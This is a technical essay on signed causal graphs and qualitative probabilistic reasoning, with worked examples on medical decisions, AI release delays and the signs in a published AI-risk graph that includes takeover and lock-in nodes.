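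The same reasoning could help with evidence about AI laws. Suppose that countries with more AI companies have both more AI laws and more AI accidents. The product of these two signs is positive, so a comparison between countries makes the laws look less helpful than they are. If countries with more laws had more accidents, we would learn little about whether the laws work. If they had fewer accidents, that would be evidence that the laws help, and by more than the raw difference suggests. If other common causes biased the comparison in the opposite direction, we could no longer determine the direction of the overall bias from the signs alone.

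### Monotonic effects

VanderWeele and Robins (2009), in *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs*, define signs for graphs whose arrows are causal. They write each node as a function of its direct causes and a random draw, which stands for everything else that affects it:

Y = f(A, other direct causes, draw).

They also require the draws for different nodes to be independent, so the graph must include any factor that directly causes two or more of its nodes.

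A has a positive monotonic effect on Y if raising A never lowers Y, whatever the values of the other direct causes and the draw. This condition is demanding because the draw includes whatever is specific to one person, company or year. A drug that saves thousands of patients but kills one who would otherwise have lived does not have a monotonic effect on survival.

VanderWeele and Robins also define a weak monotonic effect, which concerns only probabilities. It is Wellman's positive influence applied to a causal arrow. Suppose that 50 of 100 similar patients would survive without an operation and 70 would survive with it. The operation then has a weak positive effect on survival. It might save 20 patients and kill none, or save 30 and kill 10. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the operation, so no data can establish a monotonic effect in the strong sense. Researchers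 can check the weak version if they have data on every factor in the graph.

An arrow with neither a positive nor a negative effect has no sign, which is equivalent to a "?" in the sign tables. Suzuki and colleagues add that a node in a signed graph should have a name that shows its direction, such as "male" instead of "sex".

### Why positive paths give a positive effect

*Signed directed acyclic graphs for causal inference* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2010) shows that if every path along the arrows from A to Y is positive, setting A to a higher value makes Y at least as likely to exceed any given threshold, even when there are other nodes in between. If every path is negative, setting A higher makes Y no more likely to exceed it.

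To see why, suppose at first that every arrow on these paths is positive. Imagine two copies of the world with exactly the same random draw at every node. The only difference is that someone sets A to a higher value in the second copy. We can then compare the copies node by node, taking causes before their effects:

1. A node that A does not affect has the same causes and the same draw in both copies, so it has the same value.
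2. Take the earliest node after A on any path to Y. Its draw and its other causes are the same in both copies, but A is higher in the second. The arrow from A is positive, so the node cannot be lower in the second copy.
3. Each later node on a path to Y has causes that are either the same in both copies or higher in the second. If we raise these causes one at a time, none of the changes can lower the node.
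4. Continuing in this way, we reach Y, which cannot be lower in the second copy either.

Step 3 depends on having covered all the causes. We have, because any factor that A affects and that affects a node on a path to Y is itself on a path to Y. For every set of draws, Y is at least as high in the second copy as in the first, so it exceeds any given threshold in at least as many sets of draws in the second copy.

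Some positive paths contain negative arrows, but always an even number. We can make these arrows positive by reversing the scale of each node that A lowers, for example by replacing "dangerous releases" with "absence of dangerous releases". This works because all paths from A to a given intermediate node must have the same sign. If two of them had opposite signs, we could extend both to Y along the same route, and one of the resulting paths would be negative.

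The earlier example of inspections illustrates the proof. Inspections cut the chance that a company releases a dangerous system from 0.5 to 0.2, and a release raises the chance of an accident from 0.1 to 0.4. Each company gets two draws between 0 and 1. It releases a dangerous system if its first draw is below 0.5 without inspections, or below 0.2 with them. It has an accident if its second draw is below 0.4 after a release, or below 0.1 otherwise. A company that draws 0.30 and 0.25 has an accident only without inspections, while one that draws 0.10 and 0.25 has an accident either way. No pair of draws leads to an accident with inspections but not without them. Inspections prevent an accident when the first draw is between 0.2 and 0.5 and the second is between 0.1 and 0.4, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, the same as in the earlier calculation.

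With weak signs we know only the probabilities, but we can still choose the draws so that the proof works. In the earlier example, audits change the chances of no incident, a minor one and a severe one from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. We assign low draws to mild outcomes. Without audits, draws below 0.50 mean no incident and draws above 0.80 mean a severe one. With audits, these limits move to 0.60 and 0.90, so the outcome at every draw is the same or milder. Stochastic dominance lets us line up the draws this way at every node and then repeat the steps above. The conclusion is only about probabilities, so the audits might still cause an incident at a company that would otherwise have had none.

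VanderWeele and Robins also prove that if every path from A to Y has the same sign, the average effect of A on Y cannot be positive in one subgroup and negative in another, provided the subgroups are defined by a factor in the graph that A does not affect. The effect may still be large in one subgroup and zero in another. For example, if surgery improves survival among non-smokers but reduces it among smokers, a graph in which every path from surgery to survival is positive must be wrong.

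### Why average effects do not chain

Modellers who put a plus on an arrow may mean only that the second factor rises on average. In an invented example of how this can go wrong, a company has one working safeguard against attacks on its AI systems and considers replacing it with a new system. The new system is equally likely to work, providing three safeguards, or to fail, providing none.

| Working safeguards | Chance of stopping an attack | Probability with the old system | Probability with the new system |
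|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The new system raises the average number of working safeguards from 1 to 1.5, and each extra safeguard makes the company more likely to stop an attack. But the chance of stopping an attack falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If we gave both arrows a plus and multiplied them, we would wrongly recommend the new system.

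We can find the reason by splitting the effect into steps, as Jiang and colleagues do in a general proof. The first safeguard adds 0.8 to the chance of stopping an attack, and the second and third add 0.1 each. The new system lowers the probability of having at least one safeguard by 0.5, and it raises the probabilities of having at least two and at least three by 0.5 each. The total effect is

0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.3.

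The average number of safeguards weights all three steps equally, so it changes by −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.5. If the new system had stochastically dominated the old one, none of the three changes in probability would have been negative, so the total could not have been negative either, however unequal the steps were.

The new system in this example is a gamble, but average effects can also fail to chain when an intervention removes a gamble. In an example by Jiang and colleagues, a factor has the value 0 with probability 0.6 and the value 2 with probability 0.4. The intervention always sets it to 1, which raises its mean from 0.8 to 1. The outcome has probability 0.1 when the factor is 0 or 1, and 0.9 when it is 2, so the intervention cuts the chance of the outcome from 0.42 to 0.10. A safety standard could have this effect if it raised poor laboratories to a mediocre level but stopped a few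 others from being excellent, and only excellent laboratories made a difference.

Jiang and colleagues identify two cases in which average effects can be used. In the first, every extra unit of the middle factor changes the average outcome by the same amount, so average effects can be chained. In the second, the first arrow satisfies stochastic dominance, so the second arrow needs to hold only on average, although the conclusion is then only about the average outcome. In a longer chain with no side routes, only the last arrow can hold merely on average.

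### Reasoning from effects back to causes

The sign-propagation algorithm of Druzdzel and Henrion sends signs against the arrows as well as along them. Carter (2022) showed in *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks* that the backward step can be wrong when factors have more than two values. The counterexample has two factors, X and Y, each with the values 1, 2 and 3. The table gives the probability of every combination.

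| | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X = 1** | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.325 |
| **X = 2** | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| **X = 3** | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.275 |
| **Total** | 0.425 | 0.300 | 0.275 | 1 |

X positively influences Y. As X goes from 1 to 2 to 3, the chance that Y exceeds 1 rises from 0.38 to 0.63 to 0.73, and the chance that Y exceeds 2 rises from 0.23 to 0.25 to 0.36. But Y does not positively influence X. As Y goes from 1 to 2 to 3, the chance that X exceeds 1 rises from 0.53 to 0.83 and then falls to 0.73, so observing Y = 3 instead of Y = 2 makes X = 1 more likely.

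Carter traces the mistake to a confusion with a stricter condition that does hold in both directions. Wellman used the two interchangeably. Druzdzel and Henrion then relied on their supposed equivalence to argue that signs are symmetric, and later papers adopted the result. Under the stricter condition, when Y rises, the probability of a high value of X must grow by at least as large a factor as the probability of a low value. The table violates this condition because, as Y goes from 2 to 3, the probability that X is 3 grows by a factor of 1.09, while the probability that X is 1 grows by a factor of 1.64. Modellers could define a plus by the stricter condition, but this would exclude many relationships that people would naturally call positive, and experts who supplied a plus might not have meant anything so strong.

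Carter also examined Druzdzel and Henrion's example of a probe that measures the temperature near a space shuttle's fuel tanks. Suppose the temperature is between 0 and 10, and the probe is normally exact but occasionally breaks and shows a random number between 5 and 10. A reading of 4 can only come from a working probe, so the temperature must be 4. A reading of 6 probably means 6, but there is a small chance that the probe has broken and the temperature is below 3. The higher reading therefore makes a temperature of at least 3 slightly less likely. The original algorithm used the reading to infer the temperature, and from that a possible leak and a change in pressure. Carter showed that the signs for all three should be "?".

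A weaker conclusion still holds, since high readings and high temperatures cannot be negatively correlated. Yes/no factors avoid the problem because all the usual definitions of positive dependence are equivalent for them. Henrion and Druzdzel's story about Harry and the paw prints is therefore unaffected if we treat each event as a yes/no factor. Modellers can turn other factors into yes/no factors by choosing a threshold, for example by recording only whether the probe reads above a critical temperature.

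Predictions about interventions do not need the backward step. The proof with fixed draws starts at the node being set and moves only in the direction of the arrows. Druzdzel and Henrion's algorithm does the same once we erase the arrows into that node, if we have made no other observations. Carter also does not refute Wellman's result on combining signs along a chain. If X causes Y in the table and nothing causes both, setting X to a higher value makes higher values of Y more likely.

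Inferring the direction of confounding bias does involve a backward step, from the exposure to the common cause. In the smoking data, we inferred from a woman's smoking that she was probably young, which was safe because smoking was a yes/no factor. VanderWeele and Robins prove that, for a yes/no exposure, if every path from the exposure to the outcome is positive and every common cause affects both in the same direction, the average outcome is at least as high with the exposure as without it. They give a counterexample for exposures with more values.

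### The other arrows must stay as they were

The two copies of the world in the proof differ in the value of A, but every node responds to its causes in the same way in both. A real intervention can change those responses. Suppose AI companies voluntarily report near misses, and more reports have always led to more repairs. To get more repairs, a government starts paying companies for each report. The companies send thousands of trivial reports, engineers can no longer find the serious ones, and repairs decline. The plus from reports to repairs was correct for the reports companies used to send, but the payment changed what they reported.

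One remedy is to add the payment to the graph as another direct cause of repairs. The arrow from reports to repairs then needs a sign that is correct both with and without the payment, and here no single sign is. Modellers are more likely to notice such a problem if they think about the proposed policy before assigning signs than if they rely on past experience alone.

An intervention also has to be specific enough for someone to predict its effect. Suzuki and colleagues warn that when a treatment comes in several versions, its causal effect is hard to estimate even in a randomised trial. "More AI governance" has this problem, because it could mean licences, inspections or liability for damage. A minus sign on the arrow from governance to catastrophe supports a particular law only if the sign is correct for that version of governance.

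The same question arises for factors that nobody can set directly, such as public concern about AI. Suzuki and colleagues quote the statistician Paul Holland's slogan "no causation without manipulation", but accept that such factors can appear in a causal graph. They recommend stating clearly what a hypothetical intervention on the factor would be. A modeller could also draw each proposed measure as a separate node, with arrows to whatever it would change.

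### The graph must show everything the intervention touches

Doctors once used certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with these irregularities were more likely to die of heart disease. In a signed graph, this route from drug to death looks favourable, because the drug reduces the irregularities and fewer irregularities go with fewer deaths. As *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts, regulators approved a drug on this basis, and later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. At least two kinds of omission can produce such a result. The graph may omit a harmful route by which the drug also affects the heart. Or it may omit heart damage that partly causes the irregularities and also causes death, in which case suppressing the irregularities does less good than the correlation suggests.

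Leaving out an arrow is therefore a strong claim. Suzuki and colleagues explain that modellers should omit a direct arrow only if they are willing to assume that the first factor has no direct effect on the second for any individual in the population. An effect that seems small still needs an arrow, because the signs do not show how large effects are, and a small harmful route could outweigh several helpful ones that are smaller still.

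Many interventions act on several nodes at once. A licensing law might make companies test their systems more carefully, and it might also drive small companies out of the market. We can represent the law as a separate node with an arrow to each factor it changes. By the usual rule, the law then lowers the risk if every path from it to catastrophe is negative. The rule also extends to a package of measures if each measure has only negative paths to catastrophe. In the proof, we can introduce the measures one at a time, and none of them can raise the risk, whatever the others do. But we cannot tell from the signs how much a second measure adds once the first is in place.

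An intervention can also close a route by holding a node fixed. In the three-node example, the effect of governance on catastrophe was ambiguous because governance also increases concentrated ownership, which has a mixed effect. Suppose a competition authority keeps ownership at its present level whatever the other rules are. Ownership is then the same whether or not governance increases, so only the direct negative arrow remains and governance lowers the risk. This holds only if the authority's actions do not affect catastrophe in some other way.

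A missing common cause can make a graph predict the wrong direction for an intervention's effect, even when every factor is yes/no and every sign is correct on average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all AI laboratories are small and half are large, and that the modeller has left size out of the graph. A training course makes small laboratories more likely to test their systems carefully but makes large ones slightly overconfident. Careful testing prevents accidents only in large laboratories.

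| | Small laboratories | Large laboratories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of careful testing without the course | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Chance of careful testing with the course | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Chance of an accident if testing is careless | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Chance of an accident if testing is careful | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance of an accident without the course | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
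| Chance of an accident with the course | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.145 |

On average, the course increases careful testing and careful testing reduces accidents, so the product of the signs is negative. But the course raises the chance of an accident from 0.13 to 0.145. If the modeller had included laboratory size, the arrow from the course to careful testing would have had no sign, because the effect differs between small and large laboratories. The product would then have been "?" instead of a false minus. Separate randomised trials of each arrow would not have revealed the mistake, since both average effects are real.

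Data can sometimes reveal that a causal graph is missing a common cause. VanderWeele and Robins describe a test for an unknown factor that causes both high cholesterol and heart disease, assuming that smoking never directly reduces the risk of heart disease. If there is no such factor, smokers should have at least as much heart disease as non-smokers with the same cholesterol level and the same values of the known common causes. An unknown factor could reverse this. Something other than smoking must have raised the cholesterol of a non-smoker with high cholesterol, so that person is more likely to have the unknown factor, which also causes heart disease. Finding less heart disease among the smokers would therefore show that the graph is incomplete, if the sign and the rest of the graph are correct, but finding more would not show that the graph is complete. Nobody can run this test on AI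 catastrophe itself, but it could be used on parts of a graph whose outcomes have already occurred many times, such as cyberattacks.

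## What can be concluded when the net effect is ambiguous

Actions that people argue about usually improve the outcome through one path and worsen it through another, so the sign tables return "?" for them. Wellman expected this, and designed the planning program in his 1988 thesis to find the trade-offs in a medical decision, discard the options that were bad whatever the numbers were, and leave the rest to other methods. Even then, the signs may rule out some plans that include the action, and may also show that one should do more of it as some other factor rises.

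### Options that are bad on any numbers

Suppose a doctor can test a patient for a disease and treat it. The test and the treatment can both cause harm, and the treatment helps only people who have the disease. *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Wellman, 2013), written before the thesis, counts eight strategies. The doctor either tests or does not, and in each case treats everyone, nobody, only those who test positive or only those who test negative. Two of the eight make no sense because they depend on the result of a test that nobody ran. The signs rule out three of the other six.

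| Strategy | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neither test nor treat | Keep | May be best if the disease is rare |
| Treat without testing | Keep | May be best if the disease is common |
| Test, treat if positive | Keep | May be best if the test is accurate |
| Test, treat nobody | Discard | Skipping the test avoids its risks and changes nothing else |
| Test, treat everyone | Discard | Same reason |
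| Test, treat only if negative | Discard | Some other strategy is always at least as good |

The last case, "treat only if negative", is harder to rule out because no single strategy always beats it. If the test misses most cases and the treatment is nearly harmless, treating only the negatives is better than treating only the positives. Wellman therefore compares it with tossing a biased coin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test is positive for 70 percent of sick people and 20 percent of healthy people. Treating only the negatives then reaches 30 percent of the sick and 80 percent of the healthy. A doctor who skips the test and treats each patient with probability 0.3 also reaches 30 percent of the sick, but treats only 30 percent of the healthy and causes no complications from testing. The coin's expected result is a weighted average of treating everyone and treating nobody, so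 one of those two must be at least as good as the coin. We can therefore discard "treat only if negative" without numbers, though we need them to choose between treating everyone and treating nobody.

A program with a full set of probabilities would reject the same strategies because they scored badly. Wellman argues that this misses the reason for rejecting them, which does not depend on any of the scores. The signs also apply more widely than exact numbers do. Severe disease is worse than mild disease for patients of every age, but how much worse varies from patient to patient.

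### Synergy and thresholds

Two factors are synergistic if raising one increases the effect of the other. Wellman makes this exact in the same way as the plus sign. Factors *a* and *b* have positive synergy on *c* if, for all values a₁ > a₂ and b₁ > b₂, every threshold t and every combination x of the other direct causes,

Pr(c > t | a₁, b₁, x) − Pr(c > t | a₂, b₁, x) ≥ Pr(c > t | a₁, b₂, x) − Pr(c > t | a₂, b₂, x).

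The left side is the effect of raising *a* when *b* is high, and the right side is the effect of raising *a* when *b* is low. For negative synergy, ≥ becomes ≤, and for zero synergy it becomes =. Swapping *a* and *b* gives the same condition.

The signs of two effects do not determine the sign of their synergy. Suppose each of two faults, when present, independently causes an accident with probability 0.5. The first fault raises the chance of an accident from 0 to 0.5 if the second is absent, but only from 0.5 to 0.75 if the second is present. Both effects are positive, but the synergy is negative because each fault adds less risk when the other is present.

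For decisions, the outcome that matters is utility, a number for how good the result is. Positive synergy on utility means that the gain from raising *a* is at least as large when *b* is high:

u(a₁, b₁) − u(a₂, b₁) ≥ u(a₁, b₂) − u(a₂, b₂).

Wellman's main example is an aneurysm, a bulge in the body's largest artery that can burst and kill the patient. Surgery can repair it but can also kill the patient. The numbers below are invented, and utility is the probability of being alive in five years.

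| | Small aneurysm | Large aneurysm |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Repair | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Gain from repair | −0.10 | +0.20 |

Repair has no definite sign here because it helps patients with large aneurysms and harms those with small ones. But the synergy between repair and size is positive, because the effect of repair is better when the aneurysm is large. The best policy is to repair only the large ones. If a scan leaves the size uncertain, the surgeon should operate when the probability p that the aneurysm is large is at least one in three, the point where the expected benefit, 0.20p, equals the expected harm, 0.10(1 − p).

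Even without the numbers, we would know that if repair is worthwhile for a small aneurysm, it is also worthwhile for a large one, because the gain is at least as big. We can therefore rule out repairing only the small ones, which leaves repairing none, only the large ones or all of them. When size has many possible values, the same argument shows that the best policy is to operate above some threshold size and not below it. The signs alone don't determine the threshold, which may lie below the smallest aneurysm or above the largest.

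We can often derive a synergy from a graph instead of assuming it. Suppose that an action *a* and a factor *b* both affect *c*, and that *c* affects utility. Wellman proves that the synergy between *a* and *b* on utility is the sum, using the ⊕ table, of four terms:

- the synergy of *a* and *b* on *c*, times the sign of *c* on utility;
- the synergy of *a* and *c* on utility, times the sign of *b* on *c*;
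- the synergy of *b* and *c* on utility, times the sign of *a* on *c*;
- any direct synergy of *a* and *b* on utility.

For the aneurysm, *a* is repair, *b* is size and *c* is rupture. Repair prevents more ruptures when the aneurysm is large, so repair and size have negative synergy on rupture. Rupture is bad, so the first term is − ⊗ − = +. The other harms of surgery matter less for a patient whose aneurysm ruptures, so repair and rupture have positive synergy on utility. Size makes rupture more likely, so the second term is + ⊗ + = +. The last two terms are zero because size affects utility only through rupture. The total is +, even though the sign tables give "?" for the effect of repair itself.

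The same method works for digitalis, the heart drug whose net effect was ambiguous in Wellman's graph. The signs and synergies imply that the best dose falls as the patient's blood calcium rises, because calcium increases the drug's toxic effect. An earlier program for digitalis relied on a general rule about drug sensitivity that its designer wrote by hand.

### Where SUDO-PLANNER stopped

Wellman ran the program, called SUDO-PLANNER, on a case from the files of a Boston hospital. The patient had a large aneurysm, and diseased arteries to the heart and brain made a heart attack or stroke during surgery more likely. The doctors could test how severe the disease was in each set of arteries and treat it before repairing the aneurysm.

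SUDO-PLANNER builds a signed graph in steps from a store of medical knowledge. After each step, it looks for an action whose effect on utility has a definite sign, or that is synergistic with something the doctors can observe. It compares classes of plans. One class dominates another if, for every plan in the second, the first contains a plan that is at least as good. The program can therefore discard a dominated class without working out which plan is best.

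After about two minutes it had thirteen rules for this patient. Doctors should be more willing to repair the aneurysm the larger it is, and less willing the worse the other two diseases are. They should be more willing to do a heart bypass the worse the heart disease is, and more willing to repair the aneurysm if they have done the bypass. These rules exclude plans such as "repair the aneurysm only if the heart disease is severe". They do not settle whether this patient should have the operation.

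The program needed help to get this far. In five places the signs conflicted and Wellman supplied the answer by hand. Wellman calls this limit the "tradeoff barrier", and the clearest example is the rule about heart disease, which seems obvious but depends on three considerations:

- Surgery adds more to the risk of a heart attack when the heart disease is worse, which counts against the repair.
- Preventing a rupture is worth less to someone who may soon die of a heart attack, which also counts against it.
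- The same person has less to lose from the other risks of surgery, such as a stroke, which counts in favour of it.

The third consideration is real and could matter most for a different operation. Here the first easily outweighs it, but signs cannot represent that difference in size. The resulting "?" also blocked every conclusion about the heart tests and the bypass. The rules that link the repair to the other two diseases therefore depend partly on Wellman's own judgement of which effects are larger.

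The case shows that the method can work on a realistic problem, but is weak evidence that it usually would. Wellman ran only this case in full, and small changes to the stored knowledge could weaken or even invalidate the program's conclusions.

### Qualitative influence diagrams

A qualitative influence diagram is a signed graph with added decision nodes, which stand for choices, and a single value node, which stands for utility. The signs on arrows into the value node have their usual meaning. *Decision Making in Qualitative Influence Diagrams* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 1998) gives an algorithm for diagrams in which every factor and decision is yes/no. It sends a plus from the value node back to each decision, multiplying and adding signs on the way. A decision that receives + is worth taking, one that receives − is not, and 0 means both choices are equally good. If a decision receives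 "?", the algorithm looks for a synergy that might determine the sign.

Their fictitious example is whether to remove a child's tonsils. With tonsillitis, the utility is 0.5 if the surgeon operates and 0.2 if not. Without tonsillitis, it is 0.5 if the surgeon operates and 1.0 if not. The operation's effect on utility is marked "?" because its sign depends on whether the child has tonsillitis, and the operation and tonsillitis have positive synergy. From these two signs alone, a modeller can infer that operating is right with tonsillitis and wrong without it, because the opposite pattern would make the synergy negative. Once a doctor has established that the child has tonsillitis, the algorithm recommends the operation.

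Renooij and van der Gaag's rule can recommend the worse option because it uses the sign at the tonsillitis node, which is + even when a sore throat has only made tonsillitis more likely. For a child with a sore throat and no further diagnosis, the rule would recommend operating. By their own probabilities, though, a sore throat raises the chance of tonsillitis from 0.10 to about 0.51, and operating is better only if that chance is above 0.625. The expected utility of operating on this child is 0.50, while that of waiting is about 0.59. The signs show only that a sore throat strengthens the case for operating.

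The algorithm's answer also depends on "?" meaning that the sign of the effect actually reverses. If "?" means only that the sign is unknown, the operation might be right for every child or for none, and the synergy cannot rule out either possibility.

### An illustration: delaying the release of an AI model

Suppose a company has built an AI model and must decide whether to release it now or spend three more months looking for flaws and fixing them. The graph and numbers in this example are invented.

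| Arrow | Sign |
|---|---|
| Delay → accident | Decreases |
| Delay → lost benefits | Increases |
| Serious flaw → accident | Increases |
| Serious flaw → problems found in tests | Increases |
| Accident → utility | Decreases |
| Lost benefits → utility | Decreases |

The effect of delay on utility is (− ⊗ −) ⊕ (+ ⊗ −) = ?, so the graph does not show whether the company should wait. But delay prevents more accidents when there is a flaw to fix, so delay and a flaw have negative synergy on accidents. Because accidents reduce utility, this contributes positive synergy on utility. The other three terms in the synergy on utility are zero if the flaw matters only through accidents and the harms of an accident and a delay add up. If finding more problems in tests raises the probability of a flaw, the company should delay more readily when it finds more of them.

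Suppose an accident causes 100 units of harm. If the AI model has a flaw, the chance of an accident is 0.20 with an immediate release and 0.05 after a delay, so waiting reduces expected harm by 15 units. If the AI model has no flaw, waiting does not reduce expected harm.

| Problems found | Chance of a flaw | Harm avoided by delay | Best choice if delay costs 1 | Best choice if delay costs 6 | Best choice if delay costs 12 |
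|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.1 | 1.5 | Delay | Release | Release |
| Some | 0.3 | 4.5 | Delay | Release | Release |
| Many | 0.6 | 9 | Delay | Delay | Release |

All three costs are compatible with the same signs, but no cost would make it right to delay after finding few problems and release after finding many.

The signs may also rule out some testing plans. If tests cost money and serve only to inform the release decision, then testing the model and releasing it whatever the results is dominated by releasing it without testing. In practice, developers also use test results to repair the model, which adds another path from testing to utility, so a company that tests and always releases may be acting sensibly.

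### When the rule about delay fails

The rule works only if the number of problems found is a good guide to danger. A company that doubles its testing staff may find more problems in a safer model, so the rule applies only to results from comparable tests. Even then, a higher count may not mean more danger, as with Carter's faulty temperature probe. If an automated grader occasionally breaks and flags hundreds of harmless answers, ten reported problems might be stronger evidence of a flaw than five hundred. The company could avoid this by recording only whether the count passes a threshold.

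Delay must also help at least as much when the flaw is worse. Suppose that a three-month delay cuts the chance of an accident from 0.05 to 0.01 for a minor flaw, but only from 0.20 to 0.19 for a deep one that nobody knows how to fix. Delay then reduces the expected loss from accidents by 4 units for the minor flaw and 1 unit for the deep one. If delay itself causes a loss of 2 units, the company should delay the model with the minor flaw and release the one with the deep flaw. This absurd advice comes from leaving out the option of cancelling the release. If cancelling prevents every accident and causes a loss of 12 units, it is the best choice for the deep flaw, while delay remains the best for the minor one.

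The losses from delay may also grow with the number of problems. A more capable model may fail more tests but also bring larger benefits, which a delay would postpone. Or a competitor that uses similar methods may be about to release a model with the same flaw, in which case an accident may happen anyway and waiting prevents less. In either case the synergy becomes "?", and the company needs numbers to know whether worse test results should make it more or less willing to delay.

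Synergy is sufficient for a threshold rule but not necessary. Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, derived a necessary and sufficient condition for the best choices to move in one direction as a parameter changes. An important part of this condition is single crossing, which requires that if delay is worthwhile at some number of problems, it is also worthwhile at any higher number. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, showed that much weaker conditions are enough to compare just two cases, such as one company before and after a new law.

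Quah and Strulovici point out that the weaker condition, single crossing, can fail when we average over possibilities the company is uncertain about. Suppose competitors are equally likely to wait or not. If they wait, delay gains 4 units when tests find few problems and 2 when they find many. If they do not wait, delay loses 2 units and 6 units. Single crossing holds in both situations, since delay is always right in the first and always wrong in the second. But the average gain is +1 with few problems and −2 with many, so the company should delay only when tests find few, which violates single crossing. Positive synergy in both situations would rule this out, because the gain from delay would not fall in either situation as the number of problems rises, so the average gain would not fall either.

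Adopting the rule can also change the test results. Staff who want an early release have a reason to search less thoroughly once they know that a long list of problems will delay it. A short list is then weaker evidence of safety than it was when the company chose its threshold.

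## The signs in one published AI risk graph, worked through

The AI Transition Model is a signed causal graph of how the arrival of very capable AI could turn out. It is part of the Longterm Wiki, a project of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small nonprofit that builds software for estimation and forecasting. Language models wrote the wiki, and one of them, Anthropic's Claude, generated most of the arrows in the graph. Nobody has maintained the wiki since May 2026, and everything below concerns the version from early 2026. The model is useful here because every arrow has a sign, there are no loops, and the graph is small enough to check by hand, but it has no special authority about AI risk.

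### What the graph contains

The graph has seven root factors: misalignment potential, misuse potential, AI capabilities, AI uses, AI ownership, civilizational competence and transition turbulence. These affect three scenarios, namely AI takeover, human-caused catastrophe and long-term lock-in (the permanent entrenchment of values, power structures or ways of forming beliefs). The scenarios in turn affect two outcomes, existential catastrophe and long-term trajectory. Of the 25 arrows, 18 are labeled "increases", 2 "decreases" and 5 "mixed". The arrows also have strength labels and the factors have scores from 0 to 100, but the sign rules use neither.

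The arrows around AI takeover matter most for what follows. The table's descriptions paraphrase Longterm Wiki's *AI Takeover* and *Long-term Lock-in*.

| Arrow | Sign | How the wiki describes the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment potential → AI takeover | Increases | Risk that AI systems pursue misaligned goals |
| AI capabilities → AI takeover | Increases | Overall capability of the most advanced systems |
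| AI uses → AI takeover | Increases | How people deploy and apply AI |
| AI ownership → AI takeover | Mixed | Who controls AI and benefits from it |
| Civilizational competence → AI takeover | Decreases | Society's ability to manage the transition wisely |
| Transition turbulence → AI takeover | Increases | Disruption during the transition |
| AI takeover → existential catastrophe | Increases | AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs |
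| AI takeover → long-term trajectory | Increases | As above |
| Long-term lock-in → long-term trajectory | Mixed | AI makes certain conditions permanent |

All seven root factors also have an arrow to lock-in, while lock-in has no arrow to existential catastrophe. Most of the results below depend on one of these two features.

### Existential catastrophe

Capabilities increase takeover and takeover increases existential catastrophe, so that path is + ⊗ + = +. Civilizational competence decreases takeover, so its path through takeover is − ⊗ + = −. The paths through human-caused catastrophe have the same signs, so both factors get a definite sign. The middle column of the next table gives the result for every root factor, and the last column shows the results after adding a single arrow, discussed below.

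| Root factor | Effect on existential catastrophe | Same, with a mixed arrow from lock-in added |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment potential | + | ? |
| Misuse potential | + | ? |
| AI capabilities | + | ? |
| Transition turbulence | + | ? |
| Civilizational competence | − | ? |
| AI uses | ? | ? |
| AI ownership | ? | ? |

Five of the seven factors have a definite sign. AI ownership is ambiguous because its arrow to takeover is mixed. AI uses is also ambiguous. Its path through takeover is positive, so the ambiguity comes from its path through human-caused catastrophe. The diagram on the wiki's takeover page has a mixed sign for AI uses where the master graph has "increases", but the total for this outcome is "?" either way.

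The descriptions in the first table suggest why these two factors have no sign. The other factors are amounts of something, such as capability or disruption, but "who controls AI" and "how people apply AI" are topics that can't increase or decrease, so a modeller who has to choose a sign has little choice but "mixed". Some of this ambiguity might disappear if the modeller replaced AI ownership with, say, the largest company's share of computing power. The effect of that share could still reverse with circumstances, as in the earlier example of owners who race each other, but the mixed sign would then at least be a claim about the world.

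The definite signs for the other five factors depend on the graph having no arrow from lock-in to existential catastrophe. Longterm Wiki states, however, that lock-in may contribute to existential catastrophe if it prevents people from correcting their course. It also describes a good form of lock-in, in which beneficial institutions become stable and safe from decay. Such institutions could presumably help to prevent a catastrophe. Both statements together support adding the arrow and marking it mixed. Every root factor feeds lock-in, so each would then have a path with the sign "?", and none of the five would keep a definite sign.

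A modeller could resist this by marking the new arrow "increases". Any factor that increases takeover, human-caused catastrophe and lock-in would then keep its plus sign. Some definitions would also make the new arrow partly redundant. If existential catastrophe includes a permanent loss of human influence over the future, as it does for Sienicki and Sienicki, some forms of lock-in are already examples of it and need no causal arrow. Either way, the modeller has to define the two nodes before anyone can rely on the graph's answer for any of the seven factors.

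The arrow from takeover to existential catastrophe can be challenged in a similar way. Longterm Wiki attaches the condition that the AI's values are misaligned with humanity's. This condition is compatible with a plus, which allows for cases with no effect. But suppose that a well-aligned AI in control would prevent a nuclear war that people would otherwise have fought. Takeover would then lower the risk in some circumstances and raise it in others, so its arrow would have to be mixed, and every root factor that feeds takeover would become ambiguous. Few people who worry about takeover would accept this as a practical argument, but it shows that the plus is correct only if takeover never lowers the risk, and that the signs of all those root factors depend on it.

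### The long-term future

None of the seven root factors has a definite effect on long-term trajectory. Each has a path through lock-in, and the arrow from lock-in to trajectory is mixed.

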